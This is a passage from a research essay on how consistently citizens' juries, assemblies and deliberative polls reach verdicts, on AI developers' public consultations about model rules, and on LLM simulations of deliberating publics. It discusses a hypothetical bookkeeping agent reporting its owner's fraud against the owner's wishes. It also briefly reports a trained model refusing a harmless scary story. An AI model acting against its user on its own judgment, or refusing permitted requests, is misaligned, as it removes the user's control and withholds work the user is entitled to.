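| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

These totals combine the votes of two juries, which voted similarly on every scenario except job applicants. There, Manchester split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose B. The combined total of 20 votes for B doesn't show this difference. If both juries had come from the same population, a gap that wide would appear less than 2 percent of the time on any one question, or about 7 percent of the time on at least one of four. It may still be due to chance, but the cities may also differ, or the two discussions may have gone differently. In the criminal justice scenario, System A led by only two votes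 out of 36, so another pair of juries could easily have put B first.

Written recommendations are harder to compare than votes. Street, Fabrianesi and colleagues (2021), in *Sharing administrative health data with private industry*, asked two Australian juries under what circumstances governments should share health data with companies for research. The 19 jurors in Parramatta and the 20 in Wollongong followed the same weekend programme, and each jury then wrote its own recommendations. All but one of the 39 jurors supported sharing in principle. Both juries wanted independent oversight, penalties for misuse and payment from the companies. Street and colleagues describe the two sets of recommendations as very similar.

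The juries differed more on the details. The Parramatta jury made no recommendation on patients' consent because its jurors thought consent unworkable. The Wollongong jury discussed it at length and split, with 13 for letting the oversight panel waive consent and 7 for letting people opt out. The Parramatta jury would not make companies publish results that hurt their commercial interests, while the Wollongong jury wanted publication whenever the results were of public interest or concern. The same prediction could have been right for both juries on whether they would call for public oversight of data sharing, but not on whether they would say companies must publish their findings.

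Some legal scholars see a benefit in verdicts that vary. *Second-Order Diversity Revisited* (Abramson, 2014) discusses Heather Gerken's defence of the fact that trial juries with different members decide similar cases differently, which most people consider a defect. One attraction is that people who usually lose votes are sometimes in the majority. This is a reason to value having many juries, but it doesn't help a company that convenes one jury to find out what the public would think, because the company can't tell whether other juries would have decided differently.

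### Three assemblies, three electoral systems

Paired juries hear the same witnesses, so they can't show how much a verdict would change if the place and programme changed. Three citizens' assemblies on electoral reform, held between 2004 and 2007, differed in both. British Columbia's assembly chose the single transferable vote over a mixed-member system, while Ontario's 103 members recommended a mixed-member system. The 143 members of the Dutch assembly decided early to keep their country's proportional system and suggest changes to it.

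*Citizens' Assemblies and Policy Reform in New Zealand* (Hayward, 2013) reports that researchers who studied all three assemblies favoured the explanation that they chose differently because their communities were different. This makes sense for the Netherlands, which already had proportional representation. It is less convincing for the two Canadian provinces, because both used first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins, and Ontario's organisers used British Columbia's assembly as their template.

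They did make some changes, which Rose (2007), the assembly's academic director, describes in *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*. Ontario's members judged electoral systems against principles that a committee of politicians had drawn up beforehand, whereas British Columbia's members chose their own. Ontario's members also tried out the systems in mock elections that decided which snacks they would get. In one session, three former politicians talked about their work, including the importance of helping people in their districts. This talk might have made members keener on a system that gives each district its own representative, but with only one assembly per province, nobody can separate the effect of the programme from that of the place.

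Timing may have mattered as well. Members in British Columbia leaned towards a mixed-member system until the final phase, when opinion shifted to the single transferable vote. If they had voted before the summer, the two provinces might have made the same recommendation.

Random selection can't explain why the British Columbia and Ontario assemblies reached different verdicts. A random sample from a province that favoured the mixed-member system would almost never vote 123 to 31 against it, as British Columbia's assembly did. In Ontario, only 16 of the 103 members preferred the existing system to the assembly's mixed-member design. Members of an assembly spend months with the same teachers and with one another, so they can reach a large majority that another assembly would not reproduce. A landslide in an assembly is therefore weaker evidence that a second body would agree than a landslide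 in a deliberative poll, where people answer privately after a weekend.

More generally, though, all three assemblies endorsed a system that gives parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that each would back proportional representation, but predicting the exact system would have been much harder.

Mini-publics on assisted dying have been more consistent. In Jersey in 2021, 18 of 23 citizens' jurors supported allowing it. So did about three quarters of the 184 members of France's Citizens' Convention on the End of Life in 2023, and 20 of the 28 members of a jury that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics convened in England in 2024. With majorities this large, even small juries should usually agree. If three quarters of a population would favour it after deliberation, a random jury of 23 would vote against it less than 1 percent of the time.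 But surveys in France and England had found majorities in favour for years, so the baseline forecast of no change would also have been right about the principle. The same bodies could still have differed on who should qualify and on whether a doctor or the patient should administer the drug.

### Witnesses, procedure and answer options

The answer options can change a result considerably, even with the same jurors. In the 2018 juries on patient records, 13 of the 34 jurors chose "publish only" when the alternative was to give patients some kind of choice. Only four chose it in a later private questionnaire that listed the possible policies separately. Four members of the second jury voted on the second day against creating the records at all, but none of them chose "no" in the final questionnaire, which let them say yes on conditions. Some of this was a real change of mind. One juror had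 wanted the NHS body just to announce its plans, but after the discussion wondered whether people had a right to decide. Because the discussion and the new options came together, the votes don't show how much each contributed.

Witnesses probably affect verdicts too, but comparing juries that heard the same witnesses can't show this, because any effect would be repeated in each jury. In the AI juries, the witnesses for the medical scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other scenarios, the jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions. van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how jurors weighed accuracy against explanation. Both juries preferred accuracy in medicine, perhaps partly because they heard a patient describe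 the wait for a kidney.

Even when two juries follow the same programme, their sessions differ slightly. In the 2019 pair, several jurors thought the questioning of witnesses seemed rehearsed, especially in York, where the witnesses were doing it for the second time. Another York juror complained that the commercial uses of data came last, when most people were too tired to question them. In Australia, an industry representative spoke to the Parramatta jury in person, but because of illness, members of the research team presented the industry's case in Wollongong. The Wollongong jury trusted companies less, although nothing shows that the substitution was the reason.

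Procedure can cause trouble even when a jury is large enough to keep sampling error small. In 2016, a South Australian jury of about 350 people rejected a plan for a nuclear waste dump that the state government was promoting. Equality by Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* collects complaints from two jurors. One described an attempt to control the choice of witnesses, against the published rules. The other said that the organisers pushed for approval, and that the harder they pushed, the more suspicious the jury became.

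An organiser from newDemocracy, the foundation that designed the process, gave a different account. He said an earlier jury of 54 had run smoothly, but in the larger one, ten or twelve committed opponents had found one another, cornered other jurors and insisted that they wear red dots on their name badges to show they would vote no. He planned to keep future large juries in groups of 30 to 40 for the first four days so that a few determined people could not dominate. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute, and they disagree about who applied the pressure. On either account, the atmosphere in the room may have influenced the verdict, and a forecaster could not have learned about it from the briefing documents.

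None of this measures how much a typical change in design affects a verdict. An organiser could test this by running four panels on the same question, two with one booklet and set of witnesses and two with another. If panels given the same material agree and panels given different material do not, the design is affecting the verdict.

### Which parts of a verdict repeat

On the imaginary Canadian panel on fraud, the two most popular answers were a warning followed by a report, at 33 percent, and telling only the owner, at 28 percent. If a second panel of 400 met with the same booklet and witnesses, it would almost certainly reject silence again. Based only on the first panel's result and the randomness of selection, there is about a 2 percent chance that support for reporting would fall from 57 percent to below half, and a nearly 20 percent chance that telling only the owner would overtake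 the warning as the most popular single answer. In a jury of 17, the order of the top three answers would be close to random.

The real cases follow the same pattern. Juries with the same programme nearly always agreed on the general direction and on questions with large majorities. They often disagreed on close votes, and the AI juries differed most on a choice among three options. The written recommendations shared their main principles but conflicted on practical points. When the place and the programme also differed, as in the two Canadian provinces, even a four-to-one majority didn't guarantee the same choice elsewhere.

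An organiser who wants a predictor to score well can therefore choose broad questions with lopsided answers, such as whether a bookkeeping agent should ever stay silent about fraud. A company that sells these agents probably knows that answer already. It needs to know whether the agent should report the owner if a warning fails, or leave the decision to the owner. A second panel is more likely to disagree with the first on that kind of question.

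## What have publics decided when asked to set rules for AI?

Since 2023, AI companies have several times asked members of the public how their systems should behave. The results are the closest existing data to a public verdict on the Canadian bookkeeping agent. In a 2023 exercise run with the AI company Anthropic, someone proposed the rule "The AI should report illegal activity". The organisers removed it because the chatbot had no way to report anyone, so the exercise produced no verdict on it. The rule would make sense today because AI agents can send emails and fill in forms.

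### A constitution by vote

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a *constitution*, a list of written principles. During training, a model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle, and the system being trained learns from these choices. Anthropic's staff wrote the list used in 2023, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. To find out what ordinary Americans would put on the list, the company then worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that researches ways to involve the public in decisions about technology.

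For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part, because pilots without this filter had produced many off-topic submissions. The filter probably made the sample overrepresent people with an interest in AI. Huang and colleagues assumed it would add little bias, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but far more people have heard of a product than have recently both read about it and discussed it.

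On the Polis platform, participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and had to vote on 30 before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They had instructions and a page of frequently asked questions, but they heard no experts and did not talk to one another. The result is closer to that of an opinion poll in which respondents write many of the questions than to that of a mini-public. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that discussion could have produced more reflective views.

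### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible. That left 275. Polis's standard method then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

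GAC = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

A statement that everyone in one group likes and nobody in the other likes scores 0, so a large group can't simply outvote a small one. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. A statement with 80 percent support in both groups fails because it scores only 0.64. The threshold is harder to meet when there are more groups. A statement with 88 percent support in every group scores 0.77 and passes if there are two groups, but scores 0.68 and fails if there are three.

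The cut-off of 0.723 came from the length of Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in it and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, because they expected their training method to work best on a text of similar length.

The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model, which produced 75 principles. For example, ten statements about bias and objectivity became four. Merging stops an idea from counting for more just because many people typed it without seeing each other's versions, but it also hides how many people thought of it. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, lists merging among the project's judgement calls and says it is uncertain whether this was the right one.

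The organisers had also written 21 "seed" statements to show participants what a useful rule looked like, and seven of these came from Anthropic's constitution. At least five of the seven reappear, some with small changes, among the 75 principles. Anthropic later gave one of them, about "the human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", as an example of the overlap between the two constitutions, which it put at roughly 50 percent. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made a material difference, since there were 275 statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. That is a good reason to think the seeds didn't sway many votes, but part of the overlap is still Anthropic's own text, which the public approved.

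Statements that set one value against another did badly. One said that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, and both failed for lack of agreement between the groups. Democracy Technologies, a publication about digital participation, reports that 56 percent voted for prioritising the needs of marginalised communities and 25 percent against, while 58 percent voted for actively correcting historical injustices and 27 percent against. Under simple majority rule, both of these would have entered the constitution. All four statements were seeds, so the conflicts in them came from the organisers, whose filter then removed all four.

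### What the public's principles are good for

Most of the 75 principles would make poor test questions for a predictor because the answers are easy to foresee. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes choosing the response "that has the most good qualities" and the one that is "as smart as possible". The median statement had a group-aware consensus of 0.70. This score is the product of the two groups' agreement rates, so both rates must be at least 0.70. That means at least 70 percent of each group agreed on about half of the 275 statements. A forecaster who always predicted approval would have been right about all of those without knowing anything about AI.

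The rejected statements are more informative. The final list leaves out seed statements that the AI should obey the user, support democracy and avoid posing as a doctor or lawyer. The last omission is a real difference from Anthropic's constitution, which has separate principles against appearing to give medical, legal and financial advice. The public's list also put more weight than Anthropic's on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. A forecaster who assumed the public would want what the developer wanted would have missed these differences.

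The principles also give little guidance about the bookkeeping agent. One calls for the most law-abiding response, which might mean reporting the owner. Three others call for the response that is most helpful to the user, least invades privacy or most respects human autonomy, which might mean staying silent. Huang and colleagues didn't ask participants how to settle such conflicts, and left them to the model.

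To test whether the public constitution changed a model's behavior, Anthropic trained two small versions of Claude that were identical except for their constitutions. They scored within half a point of each other on language and mathematics tests, and people who chatted with both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability and physical appearance. It explained that the moon landings were real, while the other model declined to give a view. But it also refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles was to prefer the "least scary" response, an effect that people who approved of that idea may not have foreseen.

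These differences suggest that the principles affected the model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely it followed them. No one asked the participants whether the model behaved as they had hoped. Anthropic never offered the model to the public, but in 2024 it added one of the exercise's principles, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### Chatbots in four countries

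Meta's Community Forums are better evidence about deliberated opinion because they are deliberative polls. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the forum about chatbots, held online over a weekend in October 2023. It had 1,545 participants (336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States), whom the polling firm YouGov recruited from its online panels. Goyal and colleagues' analysis of opinion mixing has slightly fewer, 1,529. The briefing material gave arguments for and against 38 proposals, which participants discussed in small video groups run by an automated moderator.

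Only about one in ten of the people YouGov first surveyed took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to match each country's population, but this can't correct for every difference between people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots and everyone else.

The four countries held separate deliberations on the same proposals, so their answers show how much the result depends on the population. The table gives the percentage in favour of some proposals after deliberation.

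| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can delete them | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
| Use the user's online activity to personalise replies | 65 | 32 | 59 | 43 |
| Make chatbots humanlike | 48 | 40 | 54 | 43 |
| Make them as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 63 | 58 | 62 | 52 |
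| Let chatbots with an entertaining character say things some people find offensive | 46 | 45 | 49 | 53 |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romantic relationships | 38 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Let users do as they like within the law, informed or not | 64 | 47 | 48 | 42 |

All four publics opposed the secret use of past conversations but accepted it if the user was informed, and they applied the same condition to humanlike chatbots. They disagreed much more about personalisation. Support for using people's online activity was twice as high in Brazil as in Germany, although a majority in every country accepted it with the user's permission.

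The last two rows show how much the wording matters. In Brazil, 64 percent would let people use chatbots in any legal way they liked, but only 38 percent would do so when the proposal mentioned romantic relationships. A forecaster who knew only that the question was about users' freedom could have been wrong by 26 points.

Participants also chose how often a chatbot should remind people that it is a machine. In all four countries, the most popular answer was a single reminder when the user registers, but no answer won a majority. In Spain and the United States, the single reminder led periodic reminders by only about two points. That gap is too small to be reliable with panels of about 400 people, so a second panel could easily have reversed the order.

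Chang and colleagues' tables cover 36 questions, not counting that multiple-choice question. On 28 of them, the four countries were all on the same side of 50 percent, counting undecided people as not in favour. Predicting that each country would stay on the side it took before the weekend would have been right in 104 of 112 cases (28 questions in four countries). On the eight questions that divided the countries, it would have been right in only 18 of 32 cases, little better than chance. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because results near 50 percent are more likely both to divide countries and to change sides. Even so, a predictor could improve most on this simple method on the eight questions that divided the countries. They include whether chatbots should be humanlike, whether some of them may give offence, and whether they may draw on a user's online activity.

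### From chatbots to agents

Later forums were about AI agents, which act for their users as well as talk to them. According to Meta's *Community Forums*, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in one in October 2024. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* gives the forum's two questions as how agents should offer "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact.

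The first forum to involve several companies followed in November 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part, and that 503 people in the United States and India deliberated online. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing material, and some also answered participants' questions.

Participants liked using agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to risky uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones, as long as the agent asked about their preferences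 rather than guessing from their location or language.

Under the approval rule, the Canadian bookkeeping agent would need the owner's permission to report the owner. Participants were probably thinking of agents that might send money to the wrong account, where requiring the user's approval protects the user. In the fraud case, the supplier is the one who needs protection. A predictor that applied the forum's general preference for user control to this case might forecast strong support for the agent staying silent, and the forum's published findings don't show whether that forecast would be correct.

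The Collective Intelligence Project ran a round of its Global Dialogues, which collect views from people around the world, alongside the industry forum. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says the round asked how far people would trust agents and which trade-offs they would accept. In October 2025, Stanford also held a deliberative poll on Colorado's law about AI systems that make decisions about consumers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. That poll asked what governments should require of companies, not how an AI system should behave.

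### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI has mostly collected individual preferences. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what mattered most to them for AI safety. Participants wrote and ranked short statements, and OpenAI took part as what the organisers called a "committed audience". Democracy Technologies reports that the most popular statements were that people should fully understand AI systems and that there should be sufficient regulation. Worries about too much regulation came last. OpenAI said it would explore public input further but listed no specific steps.

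In the same year, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop ways of collecting democratic input. The grants were meant to produce methods, so they are less useful as a source of verdicts to predict.

A larger exercise concerned the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, judged responses to difficult prompts. All participants had to be able to read English. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Model Spec and rank the same responses by how well they followed it.

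This ranking model serves as a simple predictor that always forecasts that people will prefer the responses that best follow the Model Spec. It agreed with participants about 80 percent of the time. That agreement may not come entirely from the Model Spec, because OpenAI had previously trained the model on human preference data, and the company thinks this probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Participants also ranked the responses on their own, without a briefing or discussion, so the 80 percent measures agreement with current individual opinion. The model could be more or less accurate at predicting a deliberating panel's verdict.

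Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. As in Anthropic's exercise, people agreed on general virtues but not on where to set limits.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested new wording, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported it. In the other, a model proposed changes and tested which of them brought the rankings closer to the public's. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

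### What companies do with the answers

OpenAI adopted some of the changes and rejected or postponed others after an internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the company held back on erotica and on political content tailored to particular audiences, both of which participants had supported. OpenAI's reason was that participants judged each response in isolation. Someone who sees one persuasive political message has little reason to think about the effect of a campaign sending out millions, and someone judging an erotic story may not think about children who use the same chatbot.

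This is a reasonable objection to an opinion survey, but a company could use it to dismiss any result it dislikes. A deliberative poll could test the objection by briefing participants on both OpenAI's concerns and the case for letting adults decide for themselves, then checking whether support held up. If it did, the company could no longer say that people hadn't thought about the risks. The company would learn something new from an accurate forecast of this result, but not from a forecast that people want honest chatbots.

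Public consultation is now fairly regular at some companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* lists a Meta forum for every year from 2022 to 2025, and the lab announced a second industry-wide forum, with more companies, for 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in exercises like the 2025 one. Companies have been much less definite about what they will do with the results than the Korean government, which promised to do whatever its panel recommended on the reactors. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, says the company published the 2023 results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit from them. Meta has also described its forums as a source of "rich insights" for its products and policies.

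The companies also choose most of the questions, which affects what a predictor can learn from the answers. The published forums cover disclosure, consent and personalisation, which matter to any company that sells a chatbot, much more than they cover when an AI system should act against its user's wishes.

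## How well do AI systems predict what a deliberating public decides?

An organiser could use an AI system in three ways to forecast the Canadian panel's vote on the bookkeeping agent. The simplest is to give a language model the booklet and the question, and ask what share of the panel will favour reporting. Leike's method is to have AI agents play the participants and deliberate, and then to count their votes. The third is to predict each participant's final answer from facts such as age, party and earlier opinions, and then add up the predictions.

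Researchers have tested simulated citizens against two real deliberative polls, and the simulations did badly both times. Two other methods, asking a model directly and predicting individuals' answers, have done better, but researchers have tested them only on opinions that people gave without deliberating. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test that recorded an AI system's forecast before a real mini-public met and then scored it against the verdict.

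### Simulating the Shin-Kori panel

Jang and colleagues rebuilt the Korean reactor poll with AI agents. They based each agent on a real respondent, using first-survey answers that the committee had released. For each of six language models they made 498 agents, chosen to match the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. Each agent's instructions gave its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors.

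The agents first chose between resuming and halting construction. They then read a summary of each side's case, about 340 Korean characters long, and chose again. Next, they debated in 83 groups of six for three rounds. Each agent spoke once per round, could see the whole discussion so far, and answered the question privately after every round. The table gives the percentage who favored resuming construction among those who took a side.

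| | At the start | After the reading | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real verdict. GPT-4.1-mini came closest, missing the final share by 10 points. The baseline forecast, which repeats the first survey, would have missed it by 2 points.

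Most of the error was present before the agents began talking to one another. Their initial support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 percent, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5's starting figure was close enough to the panel's for chance to explain the gap. Reading the summaries then lowered support in five of the six models, while the real panel's support rose slightly over the same stage. Qwen-3.8-flash was close to the panel after the reading, at 61.4 percent, only because it had fallen 28 points from a starting figure that was 32 points too high.

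The agents were much better at ranking groups by their support for nuclear power than at estimating how high that support was. Jang and colleagues compared pairs of groups, such as two parties or two regions, whose real members differed by more than five points in the first survey. The models correctly identified the more favourable group in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons, but their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

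A forecaster could try to fix this by giving the agents the respondents' real survey answers. In another run, an agent's instructions for its first speech also named the side its respondent had taken at recruitment. Five models then finished with a narrow majority for resuming, between 51 and 54 percent, and DeepSeek-V4.1 finished at 43 percent. This was mostly because the agents followed their instructions. Where the named side differed from an agent's own choice after the reading, at least 88 percent of agents ended on the named side.

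Every model still predicted the outcome less accurately than the first survey alone. About a third of the respondents had been undecided, so their agents were given no side to follow, and the final totals suggest that these agents leaned towards halting. In the real panel, the undecided people who picked a side split 81 to 73 in favour of resuming. Their choices are a large part of what remains to predict once the first survey is known, and the simulation probably got them wrong.

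### Did the discussion matter?

Jang and colleagues also ran a version of the debate in which each agent still spoke three times but saw only its own earlier speeches. For all six models, the final share was within 9 points of the share after a real exchange, and the result again favoured halting.

They found the same thing in a separate set of debates on Korean environmental and family policy, where each group began with three agents on each side. Between 41 and 50 percent of agents changed sides during a debate, but so did 39 to 44 percent of agents talking only to themselves. In five of the six models, the average final count differed between the two conditions by less than half an agent per group of six. With GPT-6-sol, groups also ended in roughly the same place on six of seven questions whether the agents started all in favour, all against or evenly split. They usually ended on the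 side that most of the model's simulated citizens had chosen in a survey beforehand. The model seems to favour one answer to each question, and its agents drift towards that answer whether or not they talk to each other.

Another experiment tested how much weight agents give to one another's arguments. Each agent in the reactor simulation read an argument against its current position, and the researchers varied only the argument's stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 93 percent of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own last speech, 75 percent when it had no label, 34 percent when it was attributed to an expert, and 18 percent when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, an argument persuaded fewer agents when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no label.

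Nobody ran this test on the Korean panel, and real people may also discount what strangers tell them. But agents that largely ignore their peers would poorly predict a poll like the one in New Haven, where the discussion sessions accounted for nearly all the change on tax sharing. This weakness mattered less at Shin-Kori, where the real panel's total hardly moved during the final weekend, so a forecaster could have done well without simulating any persuasion.

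Reading the transcripts would not have exposed the problem. Jang and colleagues had two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the policy debates on how well agents justified their views, respected one another and responded to earlier points. Debates in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as high on all three measures as debates in which nearly half the agents did. Leike imagined users reading a simulated deliberation to see how it reached its answer, but they could find it thoughtful and courteous without learning whether real citizens would reach the same answer.

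These results come from one poll, and the simulation left out much of the real deliberation. The Korean participants had a month to study, then heard experts, questioned them and talked in moderated groups, while the agents had two short summaries and three turns to speak. Each agent also had only five facts about the person it was imitating, whereas Leike had asked for a page or two on each participant's experiences and convictions. Several of the six models were small and cheap, and all ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A more detailed simulation with a stronger model might do better, but it would have to improve a great deal to match a forecast that copies the first survey.

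### Models that already know the result

Nobody can use Shin-Kori to test the direct method, because the models can recall the result from the news. When Jang and colleagues asked the six models what the panel had recommended, all of them correctly answered that it had recommended resuming construction. Their answers therefore don't measure how well the models can forecast a panel that has not met.

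This problem, usually called *contamination*, affects any test on past events. Suppose a model has memorized the outcomes of 60 out of 100 old citizens' juries, each of which answered yes or no, and guesses the other 40 at random. It will be right about 80 times on those juries, but only about 50 times on the next 100, where it has to guess every outcome.

Training data about the real result might have pulled the simulated participants towards it, or training data about the controversy might have distorted the roles the model was playing. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with an invented plant called Garam and removed the date and the nearby place names. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real result, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final share for resuming fell from 45 percent to 19 percent.

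So knowledge of the outcome doesn't explain why the simulation failed. It may even have inflated the original run's performance, although the new name changed more than the models' ability to recall the verdict. Under the new name, GPT-6-luna's support for the reactors was already 26 points lower before the agents read anything, perhaps because an unknown plant lacked the associations of a real one.

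If a model had passed the test, it might have done so by recognising the case, because the disguised summaries still mentioned the 2016 earthquake in Gyeongju and the exact construction costs. Changing those details too would hide the event better, but it would also change the evidence the panel considered.

### America in One Room, without the room

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, made a similar comparison using the American deliberative poll of 2019. They built simulated citizens using 13 facts from each of 526 participants' records, and had five models answer the poll's questions before and after reading balanced briefings. Their main test included no discussion.

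The main comparison used five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether those people think clearly. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points, while GPT-5.1's simulated citizens became more hostile, by 0.50 points. The simulated citizens of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became less hostile by 1.04 to 1.42 points, roughly five to seven times the change in the real participants. DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

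In a control experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The simulated citizens of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash softened by 0.75 points, over three times as much as real Americans did after a weekend of talking with their opponents. Some of the change in simulated citizens' answers evidently has nothing to do with the arguments they read.

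The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect. Wali and Tayyab count the briefing as the treatment that people and models shared, but the participants also met one another and questioned experts, and meeting opponents may be what reduced their hostility. Feelings about the other party also differ from the policy verdicts that a company would want to forecast. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, where it moved in the opposite direction from the participants on only 12 of 47 questions. On the rest, it moved the same way or barely moved. It is still possible that a model could predict the direction of many policy shifts, even if it exaggerates their size.

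### Asking for the whole distribution

Simulated citizens answer more alike than real people do. Before the reactor simulation, Jang and colleagues gave 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from Korean national surveys. With GPT-6-sol, the simulated answers differed from the real survey results by an average of 31 points. For example, nearly all the simulated people preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61 percent of real respondents. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices from a list nearly half the time, while real pairs matched on those traits did so less than 8 percent of the time.

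For example, suppose 60 percent of retired women in Ontario would want the bookkeeping agent to report fraud. If a model plays a retired woman from Ontario a hundred times and gives the most likely answer each time, it will produce 100 votes for reporting. If it is instead asked what percentage of these women would favour reporting, it can answer 60.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared these two approaches on an ordinary opinion survey. They took 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, they had GPT-4o mini play a member of the group 20 times. Separately, they asked it once for the group's distribution of answers.

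The single direct question gave the better estimate in 77 percent of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. Its error in estimating average opinion was smaller by about a tenth of the scale. The role-played answers were much too uniform, while the direct estimates were slightly too spread out. The direct method was also cheaper, and its accuracy varied more predictably across groups and topics, which could help an organiser decide which forecasts most need checking.

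This result comes from one older model and one survey, and contamination is possible here too, because the survey came out seven months before the model's training data ended. The respondents had not deliberated, so for the Canadian panel the method would estimate what participants think when they arrive, which a real survey could measure more reliably. The organiser would still need to know whether a model given the booklet can predict how far, and in which direction, the weekend will change participants' views.

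### Predicting people one at a time

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, predicted individual choices and then combined them. Their data came from 267 volunteers who used a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election to make 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. They gave six language models extra training on the choices of half the volunteers, together with facts such as each person's age, education and political leaning. The models then predicted the choices of the other half.

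The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 77 percent of the time. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models were more accurate than a simple rule that left-wing voters always choose Lula's policies and right-wing voters always choose Bolsonaro's. The models could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, where the rule doesn't apply.

The gain was largest for group totals. The researchers measured how popular each of the 67 policies was among all 267 volunteers, then tried to estimate that popularity from a small sample. The choices of a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in popularity across policies. Adding predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers, made by a model trained on those 13, raised this to about 75 percent. When the sample included a quarter of the volunteers, the model added only 7 to 10 percentage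 points.

Good individual predictions don't guarantee a good total. Suppose that 60 percent of the Canadian panel will favour reporting, and a predictor is right about 75 percent of the participants. If it is equally accurate for both sides, it will forecast

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55,

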